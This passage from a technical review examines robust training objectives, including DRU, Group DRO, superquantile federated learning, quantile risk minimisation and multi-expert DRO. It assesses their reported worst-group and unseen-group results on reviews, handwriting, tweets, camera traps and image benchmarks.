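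The four settings differ in how many groups have their own signal and in which signals appear in training. In setting 1, 80% of groups have one, and all four kinds appear in training. In the other settings, only 20% of the training groups have one, compared with 80% of the test groups. Setting 2 includes all four kinds in training, setting 3 omits one, and setting 4 trains on two kinds and tests on the other two. Worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

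| Setting | ERM | Group DRO | Better worst-only rule | DRU by percentile, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 68.0 |

DRU leads in every setting, and its lead over the better worst-only rule grows from 1.3 points in setting 1 to 5.3 in settings 3 and 4. This regular pattern is harder to attribute to chance than the mixed results on reviews. The best version of DRU is also more consistent, since percentile ranking on misclassified examples was the best of the four versions in settings 3 and 4, tied for best in setting 2, and came second in setting 1.

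Setting 3 is a weaker test of unseen signals than it appears, because the signal missing from training is also rare in the test data. On average, about 33 of the 500 test groups have it. Setting 4 is a harder test because every signal in its test groups is new, and DRU still did well there.

The larger problem is that the groups are nearly the same. The label depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The shared signal gives that sum a standard deviation of 2.8, while a group's own signal shifts the sum's mean by at most 0.5, and two of the four signals do not shift it at all. Every group also follows the same sine rule, so a network that learned it would do well on all of them, including groups with unfamiliar signals.

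If the groups are practically identical, the worst one is mostly the unluckiest, and its accuracy should follow from the average. In setting 3 it roughly does. The middle column gives the lowest score to expect from 500 groups of 75 examples if the model were equally accurate on all of them:

| Method, setting 3 | Average accuracy | Expected worst group | Actual worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 | 52 | 50.7 |
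| Group DRO | 75.7 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Worst-only, all examples | 77.4 | 62 | 64.0 |
| DRU by percentile, misclassified | 81.0 | 66 | 69.3 |

DRU's worst group is about 3 points better than expected, but chance alone moves this minimum by about 2 points. Most of DRU's advantage on the worst group therefore comes from learning the common rule better. That is a real benefit, but it is not evidence that DRU protects groups that differ from the rest.

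It is also unclear whether the rank weights were responsible. In setting 3, the worst-only rule upweighted one group in 1,000, and its average accuracy was 8.5 points higher than ERM's. In the other settings, it was 6.4 to 10.0 points higher. A group with at most 0.5% of the weight can hardly have that effect when the same rule can be learned from every group. The ERM networks may have trained less well for some other reason, which could also account for part of DRU's 3.6-point lead in average accuracy over the worst-only rule.

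### How real reviewers differ

Real reviewers use different labelling rules, so the same lukewarm sentence may come with three stars from one person and four from another. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study this situation, in which the best prediction for an input depends on the group, and use product reviewers as one example.

In such a case, a model that sees only the text must be wrong about one of the two people, and changing the group weights can only change which one. The artificial data has no such conflict, so a method can raise both the worst group's accuracy and the average, as DRU did. On the Amazon reviews, percentile DRU raised the worst user's accuracy but lowered the average. This is consistent with a conflict between reviewers' needs, though chance could produce the same result.

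Zhu and colleagues propose giving the model information about the group as well as the input. For a new reviewer, this can be other texts by the same person, without their star ratings. They prove that such information never raises the lowest achievable average error, and that it lowers this error if it changes the best prediction in cases where one answer is clearly more likely than the others. Their experiments on language and image tasks support the theory. Their approach may be a more promising way to improve predictions for new reviewers than any choice of weights, provided the reviewers have written enough and the developer is allowed to use their texts.

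As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the DRU experiments and no published test of DRU on a language model newer than DistilBERT, which dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards. A stronger model would probably misread fewer reviews, but it still could not infer from a single review how generous the reviewer is with stars. A useful new test would train each method many times, tune Group DRO's step size and weight decay as carefully as DRU's cutoff, and report the mean of the weakest tenth of users along with the minimum.

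## Other softened objectives on unseen clients and domains

Researchers have also trained models with top-k averages, tilted objectives and quantiles of the group losses, then tested them on groups that were absent from training. The groups include individual people's handwriting, Twitter accounts, camera traps and image styles. A low loss on the weak training groups helps a new group only if the new group is connected to them. The theory behind these methods relies on one of two assumptions about that connection.

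### How new groups relate to old ones

Under the *mixture assumption*, a new group's data are a blend of the training groups' data. If a share $\pi_g$ of the blend comes from group $g$, the new group's loss is $\sum_g \pi_g L_g(\theta)$. As with seen groups in new proportions, the hard objective limits this loss for every blend. The top-k average limits it only for blends with no share above $1/k$.

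With $k = 100$, the second guarantee covers only new groups that blend at least 100 training groups. A new user who is exactly like one training user has a share of 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although the much looser limit of $k$ times the top-k average still does. The guarantee is therefore more useful for a new population of users than for a new individual.

The mixture assumption also fails when the contents of a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this on CelebA by training only on blond men without glasses and testing only on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split. In a dataset of coloured digits, rotating the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 65.9%. Both tests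 change groups that were seen in training, and an entirely new group can differ in more ways.

The proposed remedy lets the adversary shift each image's internal representation by a small distance, with larger shifts for smaller groups. It raised worst-group accuracy on the altered CelebA data to 72.1%. A large gap remains, but reweighting the groups could not have added the missing pictures of blond men with glasses.

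The other assumption is that training and test groups are random draws from one population of groups. A new group then need not be a blend of old ones, but the guarantee is only probabilistic. For a fixed model and $m$ groups with known losses, a new group is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by loss. It becomes the new worst group with probability $1/(m+1)$, which is 17% for five hospitals and 0.08% for 1,252 reviewers. With the 1,334 new reviewers in the Amazon test set, the chance that at least one does worse than all 1,252 old ones is 1,334/2,586, or 52%. The real chance is higher, because a model's losses on its own training groups are usually lower than its losses on new groups.

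The random split of the Amazon reviewers satisfies this assumption, and the clustered splits of IMDB and Yelp are designed to break it. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that it is rarely true in practice, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data to fit it better, such as by training on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and then using the system in all US hospitals, though this would not cover hospitals that open later.

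### A proof in favour of average training

Under the mixture assumption, ERM is in one sense impossible to improve on. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, study a game with many rounds:

1. The learner chooses parameters $\theta_t$.
2. The adversary chooses a blend of a fixed set of groups.
3. The learner incurs the loss on that blend, $f_t(\theta_t)$, sees the function $f_t$ and may retrain before the next round.

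After $T$ rounds, the score is the *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\theta).$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the adversary can force a regret above

$$\frac{g^2 \sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2} \log T,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the group losses. The number $g$ measures how much the groups conflict, as the size of the gradient that the adversary can always force. It is zero if one model is best for every group. ERM, which here means minimising the total loss over all the blends seen so far, has a regret of the same order, $\log T$. No other method can do better than that except by a constant factor.

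The proof assumes that the losses are strongly convex, which rules out neural networks, and that the learner sees each loss function exactly instead of estimating it from a sample. Scoring the learner by regret matters even more. Suppose the two groups have losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$, and the first group appears in nine rounds out of ten. ERM settles near $\theta = 0.1$, where the average loss per round is 0.09 but the second group's loss is 0.81. Group DRO would stay at $\theta = 1/2$ and lose 0.25 in every round. ERM therefore has much lower regret than group DRO, despite its much higher worst-group loss.

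The theorem is therefore relevant to a developer who will meet many new groups, can retrain after each one and cares about the total. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the game with a single round and no retraining is just Group DRO.

They also consider groups that lie beyond any blend. The adversary's weights must still sum to one, but each may now be as low as $-\delta$. In a single round with $m$ groups, the learner then minimises

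$$(1 + m\delta) \max_g L_g(\theta) - \delta \sum_g L_g(\theta).$$

With losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and $\delta = 0.1$, the objective is 1.04, which is higher than any of the losses. Oddly, the minus sign makes the objective fall if the two better groups get worse.

This extended game is much harder over many rounds. If the adversary can respond to the learner's choices, no method can guarantee that the regret per round falls to zero. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, the lowest possible regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. A noisy version of ERM achieves this by adding a random linear function of the parameters to the total loss before minimising it. However, it must solve a non-convex problem in each round, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a falling regret per round is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm.

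### Training on the clients with high losses

In *federated learning*, many clients, such as phones, train a shared model while their data stay on the device. The standard algorithm, FedAvg, minimises the average loss over clients. Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data*, minimise the superquantile instead, with $p$ as the fraction of clients that count. Each round has four steps:

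1. The server sends the current model to a random sample of $s$ clients.
2. The clients compute their losses, and the server estimates the loss that a fraction $p$ of them exceed. A privacy mechanism can hide the individual losses.
3. Clients below that threshold get a weight of zero.
4. The remaining clients train the model on their own data, and the server averages their results.

With $p = 1$ this is FedAvg. (Pillutla and colleagues write $\theta$ for this fraction and $n$ for the number of training clients, so their guarantee covers blends with shares of at most $1/(\theta n)$.)

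Choosing the worst clients from a sample rather than from all clients biases the objective. If no client's loss exceeds $B$, the bias is at most $B/\sqrt{ps}$, where $s$ is the number of clients sampled per round, so a very small $p$ requires a large sample to keep this bound low. The bound is $0.14B$ for $p = 0.5$ and 100 clients per round, and $0.45B$ for $p = 0.1$ and 50 clients.

Pillutla and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters, with each writer as a client, and on the sentiment of tweets, with each Twitter account as a client. None of the test clients appeared in training. Each run on the characters used 865 writers for training and 865 others for testing, and the tweets came from 438 training accounts and 439 test accounts. With $p = 0.5$ and equal weights, the mixture guarantee covers only blends of at least 433 writers, so it does not apply to individual test writers,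 and performance on them can be judged only from the experiments.

The table gives the neural networks' error rates on test clients, in per cent, averaged over five runs. AFL, or agnostic federated learning, represents the hard objective.

| Training | Characters, 90th percentile | Characters, mean | Tweets, 90th percentile | Tweets, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 28.5 | 16.6 | 49.7 | 30.2 |
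| Tilted | 25.5 | 15.7 | 46.5 | 30.0 |
| Superquantile, $p = 0.8$ | 26.2 | 16.1 | 46.5 | 30.3 |
| Superquantile, $p = 0.5$ | 23.7 | 15.5 | 50.5 | 33.6 |
| Superquantile, $p = 0.1$ | 25.5 | 16.4 | 86.4 | 52.0 |
| AFL | 45.1 | 33.0 | 57.8 | 37.7 |

On the characters, training on the worst half of the clients lowered the 90th-percentile error by 4.8 points compared with FedAvg. Both methods varied by only about one point between runs. The superquantile method also averages updates from fewer clients per round, so Pillutla and colleagues ran FedAvg with half as many clients, chosen at random. The 90th-percentile error in that run was 27.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the worst clients rather than from using fewer. This is fairly clean evidence that softened training can help unseen groups, because the model, the algorithm and the number of rounds stayed the same.

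The results on tweets provide no such evidence. The best softened methods beat FedAvg by about three points at the 90th percentile, but the results varied by about four points between runs, and FedAvg with 20% fewer clients did just as well. With $p = 0.1$, the mean error was 52% on a task with two possible answers, slightly worse than guessing. Only about five clients contributed to each round, but FedAvg with five random clients had a mean error of 32%. The failure therefore came from always choosing the clients with the highest losses, not just from having so few.

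On the characters, AFL had the highest error on both measures, whether the model was linear or not. On the tweets, the superquantile with $p = 0.1$ did worse than AFL with both kinds of model.

### Was the hard objective at fault?

AFL's results are weaker evidence against worst-case training than they appear, because the experiment used a softened objective instead of training only on the worst client. Pillutla and colleagues replaced AFL with a related method that raises each client's loss to the 11th power, because this was more stable. A client's weight in the gradient is then proportional to the 10th power of its loss. If one client's loss is 1.5 times everyone else's, it gets 58 times the weight of any other client, but that is only about 6% of the total weight among 865 equal clients.

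The optimiser is also a likely cause of the poor results. Pillutla and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of rounds for FedAvg, then used the same values for every other method. Under AFL, even the strongest clients did badly on the characters, with a 10th-percentile error of 22.9%, compared with 6.4% for FedAvg. If AFL had been raising strong clients' error to lower that of weak ones, the weak ones should have improved, but their error rose by 17 points. With the linear model, which has no poor local minima, AFL's 90th-percentile error was only 2 points above FedAvg's. The network had probably not trained well under AFL. Tuning the learning rate for AFL and comparing the worst training client's loss under each method would help to settle the question.

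Pillutla and colleagues tried eight tilts from 0.1 to 200 and reported the one with the lowest 90th-percentile error on the test clients, which gave the tilted method an advantage over FedAvg and AFL. A tilt of 1 was best on every task. At that value, a client whose loss is higher by 0.5 gets only 1.65 times the weight, so the best tilted objective was close to the average. Picking the best $p$ from the test results would have the same flaw as picking the tilt that way, and the best $p$ differed between tasks. Pillutla and colleagues suggest training several models and letting each new client choose the one that suits its data, which requires the client to have labelled examples.

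In a separate experiment on artificial data, each training client had examples from a mixture of classes, while nearly all of a test client's examples belonged to one class. With privacy noise in both methods, the 90th-percentile error was 55.7% for FedAvg and 52.6% for $p = 0.5$. Lowering $p$ to 0.25 reduced this error by another 1.2 points but raised the mean error by 0.6 points. A smaller $p$ may therefore be worthwhile when the new groups are more unusual than the old ones, provided enough clients take part in each round.

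If new clients have labelled data, the choice of objective may hardly matter. Pillutla and colleagues continued training the character models on some of each test client's examples. This reduced the 90th-percentile error from 28.4% to 8.71% for FedAvg and from 26.3% to 8.69% for $p = 0.8$.

### Minimising a quantile of the loss

Eastwood and colleagues assume that all groups, which they call domains, come from one population. Their method, *quantile risk minimisation*, minimises the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss over domains, the level that a new domain's loss stays below with probability $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.9$, the aim is the lowest possible limit on the loss in 90% of domains. Unlike the superquantile, the quantile does not depend on how far the losses in the remaining 10% of domains exceed it.

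With few training domains, the plain quantile also changes in steps and can never exceed the worst training loss. Eastwood and colleagues therefore replace each domain's loss with a small bell curve, add up the curves and take the quantile of this smooth distribution. Its upper tail extends beyond the worst training loss, so for $\alpha$ close to 1 the objective accounts for losses higher than any in training.

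Eastwood and colleagues also consider fitting a single normal distribution, which illustrates the effect. The quantile is then the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with $\alpha$. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on five training domains, and another has a loss of 0.62 on all of them. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the first model scores 0.77 and the second 0.62, so the method selects the second model even though it is worse on every training domain. This happens for any $\alpha$ above about 0.92.

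Such a preference can be right if the features that make the first model better are unreliable. In an experiment with coloured digits, colour indicated the correct class 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The digit's shape indicated the correct class 75% of the time in all three domains. A model that uses only shape has a higher error than a colour-based model in both training domains, so minimising the average error, the maximum error or any weighting in between would favour the colour-based model. Accuracy on the test domain was 27.9% for ERM and 29.0% for Group DRO. Quantile risk minimisation reached 71.4% after some initial training with ERM, but only 53.4% without it.

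Using a very high $\alpha$ is a different remedy from softening. It penalises differences between domains, much as the negative weights in the extended game do, and it helps only when similar performance across the training domains is a sign of reliability. The developer has to assume this in advance, because relying on colour would also improve performance on validation data from those domains.

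Eastwood and colleagues also prove that the estimated quantile becomes accurate as the data grow. Let $Q_f(\alpha)$ be the true $\alpha$-quantile for model $f$ and $\hat{Q}_f(\alpha)$ its estimate from the training domains. With high probability, every model in the class satisfies

$$\left| Q_f(\alpha - \epsilon_2) - \hat{Q}_f(\alpha) \right| \le \epsilon_1.$$

The error $\epsilon_1$ shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, but $\epsilon_2$ shrinks only as the number of domains grows. More data from the same few domains therefore cannot make up for a lack of domains. If five training domains are drawn at random, there is a 59% chance that none of them belongs to the worst tenth of the population, compared with about 0.003% for 100 domains.

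### Which quantile worked best

With 1,000 simulated domains, each value of $\alpha$ gave the lowest loss at its own quantile, as the theory predicts. The pattern was less regular on real camera-trap photographs, where the model trained on 243 cameras and had to identify the animals in photographs from 48 others. The table gives the loss at several points of the distribution over test cameras.

| Training | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Worst |
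|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
| $\alpha = 0.50$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| $\alpha = 0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training with $\alpha = 0.90$ gave the lowest mean, median, 75th-percentile and 90th-percentile loss, and $\alpha = 0.99$ did best on the worst camera. Eastwood and colleagues write that each $\alpha$ tends to minimise its own quantile, but only the high values did so here. At the 25th percentile, the loss was 0.46 with $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0.21 with $\alpha = 0.75$. A developer who wanted a low median loss would also have done better with $\alpha = 0.90$ than with $\alpha = 0.50$.

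The comparison with ERM does not show how much of the gain came from emphasizing weak cameras, because even $\alpha = 0.50$, which targets the typical camera, beat ERM at every point in the table. One possible reason is that ERM gives more weight to cameras with more photographs, while the quantile depends on one loss per camera. Training on the plain mean over cameras would have tested this. Comparing values of $\alpha$ is more informative, since only the objective changes. However, 48 test cameras are too few to measure the extreme tail well.

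The second dataset has far more domains but very little data in each. The task is to predict the properties of molecules, with 44,930 groups of related molecules in training and 43,793 new groups in the test. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the worst group's loss was 7.16, compared with 16.04 for ERM. However, an average group has only 3.6 molecules, so the worst group's loss may depend on a single bad prediction. The loss at the 90th percentile fell from 0.13 to 0.11, while the mean rose from 0.051 to 0.053.

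### Group DRO on new image domains

*DomainBed* is a collection of image benchmarks with only four or six domains each, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object. The usual test trains on all but one domain, measures accuracy on the one left out and averages over the choices. In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent, for settings chosen on data from the training domains:

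| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Quantile risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 43.2 | 47.8 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.3 | 41.0 |
| Mean | 63.3 | 60.9 | 64.1 |

Group DRO scored below ERM on all five datasets, though DomainNet alone accounts for more than half of the gap in the mean. Quantile risk minimisation scored 0.8 points above ERM on average. With three or five training domains, $\alpha$ has no clear meaning as a probability, and Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that tails cannot be compared meaningfully with so few domains. These results measure average performance on new domains, where there was little reason to expect worst-case training to beat ERM.

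More recent results come from *multi-expert DRO* (MEDRO), which Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, presented in 2025. The network has one shared body and a separate final layer, or expert, for each training group. Let $R_{ij}$ be the loss of expert $i$ on group $j$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i R_{ii} + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{ij},$$

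where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps each expert good at its own group, and the second lowers the loss of the worst pairing of an expert with any group. For a new group, the model averages the outputs of all the experts.

MEDRO is harder than Group DRO in that the adversary can choose among $m^2$ pairings instead of $m$ groups, but softer in that every group always keeps some weight. With three groups and $\gamma = 0.5$, the value that worked best on CelebA and Waterbirds, the worst pairing has only a seventh of the total weight.

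Jeong and colleagues tested it on three *WILDS* tasks: finding cancer in tissue slides from a new hospital, naming animals in photographs from new cameras, and estimating wealth from satellite images, where the test data combine both kinds of shift. They took the scores for ERM and Group DRO from a 2023 study.

| Training | Tissue slides, accuracy | Camera traps, F1 | Wealth, worst-group correlation |
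|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 or 84.2 | 31.0 | 0.45 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 | 23.9 | 0.39 |
| MEDRO | 87.8 | 31.5 | 0.49 |

ERM has two scores on the tissue slides, one for a network that starts from random parameters and one for a network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. This difference alone changes the score by 13.4 points, more than twice the sum of Group DRO's 2.4-point deficit to the lower ERM score and MEDRO's 3.6-point lead over the higher one. The 19.4-point gap between MEDRO and Group DRO is meaningful only if both started from the same parameters. On the camera traps, MEDRO leads ERM by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs.

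This comparison changes the network as well as the objective, unlike the federated experiments with different values of $p$. Jeong and colleagues separated the two changes on eight datasets with seen groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 67.4% with one final layer and 67.8% with several, and MEDRO reached 69.5%. Most of the gain on those datasets therefore came from the new objective. But that objective adds both the mismatched pairings and the fixed weight for every group, so the gain could come from either. The control also does not cover new hospitals or cameras.
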